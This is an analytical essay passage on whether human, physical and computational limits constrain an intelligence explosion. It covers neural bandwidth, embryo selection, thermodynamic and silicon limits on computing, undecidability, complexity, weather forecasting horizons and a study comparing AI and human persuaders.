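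The rate has little to do with how intelligent somebody is, because it measures how many choices people make, not how good those choices are. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than 0.03 bits a second. A beginner who takes equally long to pick a terrible move from the same 30 produces the same amount.

Zheng and Meister's other observation, that people pursue only one line of thought at a time, matters more for intelligence. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, although examining them all in parallel would be a powerful advantage. One explanation Zheng and Meister consider is that early nervous systems evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at once. If so, human thought inherited the restriction from navigation, and a machine need not share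 it.

### Connecting a brain to a computer

Elon Musk has said that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers, and that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth connection that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would use this connection at only about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. The implants they reviewed were slower than that. One decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, half the speed of a good typist.

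Jiang is more optimistic about the early gains. Better implants make fewer errors and can bypass damaged nerves, and software that predicts the next word saves the user some choices. But an implant that picks up more of the brain's activity also picks up words that the user considered and rejected, and only the user can confirm which ones they mean. Jiang also doubts that an implant could upload a skill such as playing the piano. The pattern of activity in one pianist's brain fits that pianist's hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, and it would have to fit the recipient's too.

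Hutter argued in 2012, without relying on any estimate of bandwidth, that the capacity of a human brain stays bounded even with a direct link to a computer, so it cannot explode. Theככombined system might, he thought, but all the growth would be in the artificial part, and the biological part would eventually be superfluous. This seems right, and if so, people could not keep up with an intelligence explosion by merging with machines. It is not an argument against the explosion itself, since the artificial part can grow without a brain attached.

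### Evolutionary trade-offs and unused genetic room

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011) that enhancing the brain itself with drugs or genetic changes usually has drawbacks, because evolution has traded one mental ability against another. Stimulants like Ritalin tend to help people who concentrate badly, but people who already concentrate well can do worse, because too much focus on one thing makes them miss others. Similarly, the Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky remembered almost everything, but the details got in the way when he had to grasp the general point.

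The argument explains why no simple pill produces genius. It is weaker as an argument for a fixed limit, because the best trade-off depends on conditions such as the food supply, and those have changed. If a brain uses 400 of the 2,000 kilocalories that somebody eats in a day, a brain that used 10% more energy would need another 40, which is less than half a banana. That could matter a great deal in a famine, but it hardly matters where food is plentiful. Chalmers also pointed out that evolution was not optimizing for the greatest possible intelligence. The balance can evidently shift a long way, since *Messing with the mind* reports that the volume of the hominin braincase tripled in about three million years, from 450 to 1,350 millilitres, though bodies grew as well.

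The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *On the Genetic Architecture of Intelligence and Other Quantitative Traits* (2014) that existing human genetic variation could make people far more intelligent than anyone has been. Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly, and nobody has close to all the favourable ones. Suppose there are 10,000 variants, and each person has a 50% chance of getting the favourable version of each. The average person then has 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with 5,200 is four standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 30,000 people. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average.

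This calculation assumes that the effects of the variants simply add up, even far beyond the range of any person who has ever lived, and that the favourable variants do no harm elsewhere. In support of Hsu, breeders have pushed many traits of plants and animals well outside their original range. But modern meat chickens grow so heavy that they often have trouble with their legs and hearts, which supports Hills and Hertwig. It is also unclear what 100 standard deviations would mean, since IQ is defined by how people rank against each other. Hsu's ideal person would still think with neurons, so if Hofman's model is roughly right, their processing capacity would be limited however good their genes were.

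Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out a more modest version in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could test several embryos and implant the one with the best genetic score. If genetic differences between sibling embryos produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, the best of two embryos is on average 4.2 points above the mean, the best of ten 11.5 and the best of a hundred 18.8. Testing more embryos brings quickly diminishing returns, so for larger gains laboratories would have to make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the selected embryos, combine them and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of picking the best of ten would add less than 130 points.

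These numbers assume that researchers know the effect of every relevant variant. If a genetic score captures only a tenth of the variance, the gain from selecting one of ten embryos falls by a factor of √10, to less than 4 points. Making human eggs and sperm from stem cells was also speculative when these estimates were made. Hutter doubts that drugs or genetic engineering could ever lead to a singularity, and these estimates don't contradict him, because every new generation of researchers has to grow up first.

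Embryo selection is one way to produce the artificially bred geniuses whom Good imagined breaking through the ceiling for machines. More importantly, if Hsu is even slightly right, a better brain than any that now exists is possible. A working emulation of one such brain would be an AI+, so the upper limit can't lie exactly at the level of the most intelligent human.

### Are some thoughts beyond people?

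The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that people could never understand some things, even with unlimited time. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys, for instance, are closed to electrons. McGinn argues that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We are acquainted with consciousness only through introspection and with the brain only through our senses, and neither can lead us to the connection between them. A different kind of mind might be able to understand that connection.

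The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything any mind can explain. His argument draws on the theory of computation, which holds that a universal computer can run any program any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper could therefore carry out every step of a superior mind's thinking. On this view, people differ from other minds only in speed and memory, and they can increase both with tools.

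But a person can carry out steps without understanding them. A child with a rulebook could work through a chess program's calculations and still have no idea why the move is good. Deutsch also needs the claim that every good explanation breaks down into parts a person can grasp, which doesn't follow from the theory of computation. McGinn's case isn't conclusive either. We would expect the problem of consciousness to remain unsolved if people are unable to understand the solution, but also if the problem is merely very hard.

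Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether a learning machine can be universal, meaning able to improve itself without limit, and whether people are an example. He gives three reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Self-improving programs such as AM and Eurisko made a promising start and then stalled. Any efficient learner needs a bias towards certain kinds of answers, which makes it worse at finding others.

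Hall nevertheless concludes that universal learning is possible, mostly because of science. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions and eventually die, but the community can try many assumptions, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. The average individual may fall just short of being a universal learner, but a machine at the human level could imitate a whole scientific community. Machines may become faster and store more information, he writes, but "they will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively" from us.

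The history of science is weak evidence that there is no limit, because we would also see a few centuries of progress if there were a limit that science hadn't reached yet. Hall's argument does show that the limits of one brain are a poor guide to what a group of brains can do.

### What a human limit means for machines

McGinn's view is less of a threat to the intelligence explosion than Deutsch's. If some thoughts are closed to people but open to other minds, machines might surpass the human level by thinking them. If people are already universal, there may be no higher kind of understanding for machines to reach, which makes Chalmers's AI++ doubtful if speed is ignored. The difference in quantity could still be enormous. Hall calculates that a human-level program running 1,000 times faster than a person could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple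 of weeks.

McGinn's idea would threaten an intelligence explosion if people could never understand how intelligence works and so could never build it. But building something doesn't always require understanding it. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and engineers now train systems whose inner workings they can't fully explain.

Some human limits would carry over to machines that copy people closely. A brain emulation would presumably still follow one line of thought at a time, even if it thought a thousand times faster. Human limits also slow any research that still depends on human researchers. Hall expected self-improvement to take off more slowly than others feared, partly because he thought it would need a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, and partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck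 drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about the programmers, since writing code became one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well.

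## Physical limits on computing machines

A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but the laws of physics still limit what it can do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. Many of these limits are too far away to matter much. To tell which are close, we first need a figure for the human level in the same terms.

### The computing power of a brain

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. Roughly 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses every second,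 so if a computer needs ten FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^15 FLOP a second in total. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this is enough. He finds figures from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 below 10%.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Simulating when neurons fire takes an estimated 10^13 FLOP a second with a very simple model of a neuron, and about 10^17 with a detailed one. Carlsmith also warns that his figures describe how much computation would be enough, and a program that doesn't imitate the brain might need far less.

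Simulating a brain takes memory as well as arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he regenerated its anatomy at every time step. Training a system also takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP on each picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

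### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. Either the computer has only moved it to another part of the memory, or it has gone into the random motion of molecules as heat. Physicists reported an experimental verification in *Nature* in 2012, one of several laboratory tests that *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) cites.

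At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy per erasure is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for 20 ÷ (2.9 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, erasures a second.

This is seven million times Carlsmith's 10^15, but that doesn't mean a 20-watt computer could do seven million times as much as a brain, because erasures and FLOP are different units. Each arithmetic operation consists of many smaller logical steps. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even the best possible chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for one operation on four-bit numbers. Many of these steps lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the three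 other input pairs.

A reliable switch also needs much more energy than Landauer's minimum, since random thermal motion would otherwise cause too many errors. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the lower limit for ordinary logic at about 4 × 10^−19 joules per switch, or about 140 times Landauer's minimum. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could use less. At that limit, with 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, 20 watts would power between 1.6 × 10^16 and 1.6 × 10^18 four-bit operations a second. This reduces the factor of seven million to between 16 and 1,600, without counting the energy needed to send signals along wires. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a gap of about six orders of magnitude between the brain and the Landauer limit, but it compares FLOP with operations on single bits,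 so the gap for ordinary arithmetic is much smaller.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information. In principle, such a machine could draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones. However, even a reversible computer makes mistakes, and erasing each wrong bit gives off at least the minimum heat set by Landauer's limit.

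### Speed, memory and distance

Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum uncertainty to get a maximum rate of computing per kilogram:

c²/h ≈ 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second

Here c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. According to Lloyd, critics have objected that Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd relies instead on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that can be told apart from the one before, where ħ is h/2π. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the limit is:

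operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

If all of a kilogram's mass counts as energy, E is 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Parallel processing doesn't raise this limit, because spreading the same energy over twice as many logic gates makes each gate run half as fast.

Nobody could use such a computer, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He calculates that removing its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the sun. He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform 10^40 operations a second. Even if one FLOP took a million of these operations, the kilogram would have 10^19 times the computing power that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a human brain.

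Heat would become a problem long before that. If only one operation in a billion erased a bit, the kilogram would give off 29 gigawatts at room temperature, about as much power as thirty nuclear reactors generate. The quantum limit on speed is therefore irrelevant to any machine that has to get rid of its heat by ordinary means.

Memory has a limit too. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, bounds a system's entropy, and hence the information it can hold, by its radius and total energy alone. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the formula:

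S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

S is the entropy, k is Boltzmann's constant, and R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system. Dividing by k ln 2 converts entropy into bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the result is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea that this bound is a general limit on information "folklore rather than established fact", because there is more than one kind of information. In their model of communication, ordinary bits stay within the bound, but zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource, can exceed it unless the sender's space and energy are limited as well as the receiver's.

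But the dispute makes no difference to computer design. *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* (2014) notes that the bound is too weak to help in planning a computer memory. Lloyd's own estimate for a kilogram of matter in a litre is only 2 × 10^31 bits. At one bit per nucleus, a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle hold 10^25 bits, about 100 million times Izhikevich's 10,000 terabytes (8 × 10^16 bits).

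The speed of light is a more practical constraint. A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R, which is a third of a nanosecond for a machine ten centimetres across. The fastest fibres take 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross the human cortex, so the machine's parts could exchange signals at least three million times faster. A machine 300 kilometres across could exchange signals as quickly as a cortex does, but a planet-sized machine could not, since light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth. Distance therefore limits a single fast train of thought much more than it limits the number of machines thinking separately.

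Chip designers already have to allow for signal delay. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia was selling in 2023, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Signal delay also rules out Chalmers's speed explosion in its literal form, where the time per doubling shrinks to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds that producing each new generation of faster chips takes time.

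Even so, Hutter argues that computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would change the world beyond recognition. This seems right for speed and memory, but for energy it depends on whether engineers can move beyond today's kind of chip.

### How far silicon can go

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors represent 0s and 1s by electric charge and lose most of that energy as heat whenever they switch. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips can get by adding up two costs:

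energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy used to charge the wires between them, assuming one wire per switch, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length, and V is the voltage. With the middle value of each range that Ho and colleagues consider possible, the two terms are about equal, at 5 × 10^−17 joules each. On present hardware, moving data often takes more energy than computing with it. Fetching one bit from main memory takes over thirty times as much energy as the logic for a 16-bit operation.

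Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Because the circuit for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy, which gives a limit of 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, so efficiency could improve about 200-fold. That estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, so a 40-fold or 1,000-fold improvement would not be surprising. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics processors, silicon will reach the central estimate in the mid-2040s.

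A newer estimate leaves much less room for improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for a different kind of hardware, puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation. (A femtojoule is 10^−15 joules.) The H100 uses about 700 for a 16-bit operation, so only a sevenfold improvement would remain. However, the article cites Ho and colleagues for its figure, and their estimate works out at 0.2 femtojoules for a four-bit operation and about 3.4 for a 16-bit one. The logic for a 16-bit operation already needs close to 100 femtojoules, so the article's figure looks more like a description of present chips than a limit on future ones.

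On 20 watts, chips as efficient as the H100 could perform about 3 × 10^13 FLOP a second, or 3% of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. At the silicon limit, they could perform about 6 × 10^15, or six times his estimate. Conventional chips could therefore eventually become somewhat more efficient than the brain if Carlsmith is about right, but not if the brain's work takes 10^17 FLOP a second. Ho and colleagues deliberately left reversible circuits, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory out of their analysis, so these could all exceed the limit.

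Being less energy-efficient than the brain wouldn't keep machines below the human level, because a computer can use more than the brain's 20 watts. A single H100 GPU uses 700 watts and performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

### Electricity, chips and money

In 2026, AI developers have to worry less about Landauer than about how much electricity they can get, how many chips manufacturers can make, and what it all costs. Consider a data centre that supplies one gigawatt to its chips, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It could run about 1.4 million H100s. How many brains this equals depends on which figure for the brain is right:

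| FLOP a second needed to match one brain | Brains per gigawatt with H100s | Brains per gigawatt at the silicon limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 140 million | 29 billion |
| 10^15 | 1.4 million | 290 million |
| 10^17 | 14,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10^21 | 1.4 | 290 |

These figures are upper estimates for raw arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication never slow the calculation, though in practice they often do. Cooling also needs electricity, and the right software has to exist. Even with the estimate in the last row, which Carlsmith thinks has less than a 10% chance of being too low, one power station is enough for a brain.

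The H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, so 1.4 million of them would have cost around $43 billion. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run one for five years would cost only about $3,000 at American industrial prices, so the chips were by far the greater expense. If manufacturers made chips much cheaper, electricity would become the main cost, and it would keep computing from becoming arbitrarily cheap even if the hardware were free. At the silicon limit and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys about 10^22 16-bit operations, which by Carlsmith's central estimate equals four months of one brain's computing.

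A shortage of power or chips could delay an intelligence explosion for years, since factories and power stations take a long time to build. It wouldn't be a permanent limit, because people or machines can keep building more. The delay matters a good deal for AI research, which needs computing power for experiments.

### Better algorithms on the same hardware

Better programs can also improve machines without new hardware, by getting more out of each operation. Hall argues on the Foresight Institute's website that these gains must be finite too. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person runs an AI program by hand, using written instructions and cards. Hall guesses that the room would be a quadrillion times slower than a computer running the same program. He then measures a program's efficiency by dividing its intelligence, which includes its speed, by its operations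 per second.

Hall argues that intelligence per operation must have an upper bound. If better algorithms could raise it without limit, some program would be so efficient that the person in the room, who handles one card at a time, could keep up with a live conversation or even think faster than the people outside. Hall considers this clearly impossible. He adds that computer scientists already have provably optimal algorithms for many problems.

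Sorting, for example, has such a bound. Putting a million names in order by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort needs at most 19 million, an improvement of more than 25,000 times. But any method that works by comparing names needs at least 18.5 million in the worst case, so hardly any further improvement is possible, no matter how intelligent the programmer is.

Hall seems right that there is a bound, but his argument implies that it is very far away. A quadrillion is 10^15, so even if a program became a billion times more efficient, the person in the room would still be a million times too slow. For some tasks, the brain is far from the bound. Someone who takes 30 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head has used 3 × 10^16 FLOP by Carlsmith's central estimate, although much of the brain was busy with other things. A calculator needs only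 one multiplication to get the same answer. Nobody knows how few operations would be enough to recognise a face or design an experiment.

Hutter goes further than Hall, arguing that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is implausible even if the algorithms improve. A finite bound alone doesn't show this. If AI research leaves as much room for improvement as sorting by pairs once did, better programs could let one machine do the work of 25,000 without any new chips. But if existing programs are already within a factor of ten of the best possible, the same machines could do at most ten times as much.

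## Problems that greater intelligence cannot solve

There is a limit to how fast any program can sort a list, but it matters little in practice because a computer can sort a million names in a fraction of a second. Other limits are more serious. Some problems have no general solution, and others take more time than anyone has. Some require impossibly accurate measurements, or facts that nobody has observed yet. These limits apply to people as well as machines. Whether they would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how close people already are to them. If people are close, a more intelligent machine would have little left to gain.

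### Undecidable problems

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof resembles Legg's argument about predictors. Suppose a program, H, could do this. Then somebody could write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of the result. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable.

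The halting problem, which is undecidable, includes questions that people would like to answer. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Knowing whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Turing proved that no single method can determine for every program whether it stops, but his proof doesn't rule out settling the conjecture.

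Walsh counts undecidability among the reasons to doubt a singularity, since no gain in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy replies that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to qualify as superintelligent, and that plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. This reply seems right. People can't solve undecidable problems either, so these problems don't mark a limit near the human level. Undecidability is also relevant to self-improvement, because no program can determine for every possible successor whether it would be an improvement. But a designer needs to find only one better successor, and human engineers have always worked without a method for judging every possible design.

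### Problems that take too long

Suppose a removal firm wants to divide some parcels between two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight. Each additional parcel doubles the number of ways to load the vans. With 40 parcels there are about 1.1 trillion ways, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs 18 minutes to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only 50 parcels in about the same time, because ten more parcels multiply the work by 1,024. For 100 parcels, even the faster computer would need 40 billion years. If the work grew only with the square of the number of parcels, the faster computer could handle about 32 times as many parcels in the same time.

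This is the basis of Walsh's computational-complexity argument. If computers double in speed every year, the firm can add one parcel a year, so exponential progress in machines brings only steady progress on the problem. With some methods, the running time grows even faster. A driver whose computer can try every possible order of 20 stops could add only two more stops with a computer a thousand times faster. Walsh concludes that complexity will limit machines' performance on many problems, however quickly the machines improve.

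The arithmetic is correct for a method that tries every possibility. A cleverer method divides the 100 parcels into two groups of 50, lists the possible weight differences within each group, and looks for a pair, one from each list, that cancels out. This takes roughly 2^50 steps instead of 2^100, so the faster computer could finish in well under a day if it had enough memory. The cleverer method doubles the number of parcels the computer can handle, while a thousandfold increase in speed adds ten. This contradicts Yampolskiy's claim that improvements on hard problems would have to come from more hardware, not from higher intelligence.

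The firm may not need an exact answer. If the loaders always put the heaviest remaining parcel into the lighter van, the two loads will usually be nearly equal. A problem that is hard in the worst case can also be manageable in the cases that arise in practice. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, although trying every order would have been infeasible.

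Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argues that these rules have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence won't be able to solve some classes of problems well, even approximately. A theorem by the mathematician Johan Håstad supports him. Suppose a town has to decide many yes-or-no proposals, and each resident names a preferred outcome on three of them and is content to get at least one. Tossing a coin for every proposal satisfies seven-eighths of the residents on average. Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than this, even in towns where some set of decisions would satisfy everybody, unless the parcel problem and thousands like it also have fast exact solutions. Few computer scientists believe such solutions exist, though nobody has ruled them out.

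Håstad's theorem is about the worst case, though, and a real town's wishes would have patterns that a good planner could use. Walsh's objection would threaten the intelligence explosion only if some step in AI design were hard in typical cases and a rough answer to it were useless. Cryptographers deliberately build problems like this, and a superintelligence might be no better than anyone else at guessing a 256-bit key. Yampolskiy hopes that quantum computers will avoid most limits of this sort, but the best possible quantum method for a blind search only reduces 2^256 tries to about 2^128.

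AI design seems unlike code-breaking because it doesn't require the best solution. Training a neural network means finding good values for its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Computer scientists proved in the late 1980s that finding the best weights is intractable in the worst case, even for a network of three artificial neurons. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights by settling for good ones. Perfect chess is also out of reach, but programs beat every human player. (Some researchers use an intractability theorem to argue that machines can't learn to behave like people, but that is an objection to reproducing human intelligence in machines.) Walsh's argument therefore establishes that there are limits, but gives no reason to think that AI researchers are close to them.

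### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they spoil the forecast. Meteorologists have long put the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error that starts at an eighth of the size that makes a forecast worthless reaches that size after three doublings, or 15 days.

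If errors doubled every five days whatever their size, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend forecasts by ten doublings, or 50 days. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller errors grow faster, because disturbances on the scale of a single cloud develop much more quickly than a storm system. Each improvement in accuracy then gains less time than the one before. If the first halving of the error gained a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain could never exceed two days. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it would limit any forecaster, however intelligent. Estimates of the limit from newer physics-based models are only slightly longer than two weeks. In one of them, reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

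Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they repeatedly adjusted the description of the atmosphere at the start to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Another 61 forecasts, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, were useful by the conventional standard for 27.5 days and still detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts after 33. The adjustments were no larger than the errors weather services typically make in estimating the current state of the atmosphere.

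Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions. They present the result as proof that such conditions exist and leave open whether anyone can find them in advance. Some of the improvement came from correcting for GraphCast's faults. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

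A more basic objection is that learned models may not reproduce the growth of small errors at all. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that tiny disturbances grow much more slowly in the learned model Pangu-Weather than in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. Pangu-Weather has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Shorter steps expose the model to more of the fast processes, and small errors begin to grow much as they do in a physics-based model. But the forecasts also get worse, remaining useful for 9.3 days in the 24-hour version and only 2.0 days in the 1-hour version.

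Shorter steps also give a network more chances to add its own errors, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues' other experiment is easier to interpret. They used a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow quantities interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow quantities, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given all the quantities showed a butterfly effect similar to the system's own, and their forecasts of the slow quantities were about seven times worse. A learned model seems to do well partly because it learns the average influence of the small processes without their rapidly growing errors.

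Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing butterfly effect differently. Because their adjusted forecasts followed the real weather for a month, they suggest that small disturbances may only weakly influence large weather patterns, so GraphCast would lose little by ignoring them. This is possible, but their evidence comes from starting conditions they chose because those conditions led to the right weather. Two weeks no longer seems a safe estimate of the limit on forecasting, but nobody has shown that a real forecast can go much further. Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, the limit is about a month, and no forecaster could tell in spring whether it will rain on a particular day in autumn.

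Weather forecasting also shows how a calculated limit on one method can be mistaken for a limit on the problem itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require 10^30 years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks don't work that way, and after training on about 40 years of records, they now match or outperform the best physics-based models.

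### Facts that only an experiment can reveal

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 blood samples, exactly one of them is infected, and a test takes a day. Testing them one at a time could take 999 days. A cleverer doctor mixes drops from half of the samples, tests the mixture, and repeats this with whichever half contains the infection, which takes ten days. An even cleverer doctor prepares ten mixtures on the first day, with each sample in a different combination of them, and tests them all at once. The ten results together identify the infected sample by the next morning.

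Nobody can improve much on this. Nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results, too few to distinguish 1,000 samples, and thinking harder doesn't make the test itself faster. Intelligence shortens the search from 999 days to one, but no further. Many questions about the world also require waiting for a result that more thought can't speed up. If a drug damages the liver only after five years, a researcher who doesn't understand the mechanism has to wait five years to find out.

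The number of experiments needed depends partly on how well people understand the data they already have. Biologists used to spend months in the laboratory finding the shape of a protein, but programs such as AlphaFold now predict many of these shapes in minutes from data that laboratories had already collected. A more intelligent machine would presumably find more ways to replace experiments with predictions, but it would still need some experiments. AI research needs them too, and Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the time between generations of AI can't get any shorter.

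### The claim that people are already near the limit

The limits described so far apply to all solvers, and none is obviously close to the human level. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people have almost reached the limit on both tasks. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed counts, but they expect few real tasks to be like that. In many tasks, they argue, randomness in the events themselves causes a high "irreducible error", and people already do about as well as anyone could.

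A coin that lands heads 70% of the time illustrates irreducible error. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who knows the coin's bias and always says 70% averages 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.21. Knowing the bias therefore improves the score by only 0.04. But a machine that filmed each toss and calculated how the coin would land could score close to zero, so an error that looks irreducible may be irreducible only for people with a certain kind of information.

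### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled and well-paid human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were writing to a person or a machine. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the pooled results in points on the scale:

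| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for a day's worth of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, although the improvement may have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

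The AI had been answering almost instantly with 294 words at a time, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

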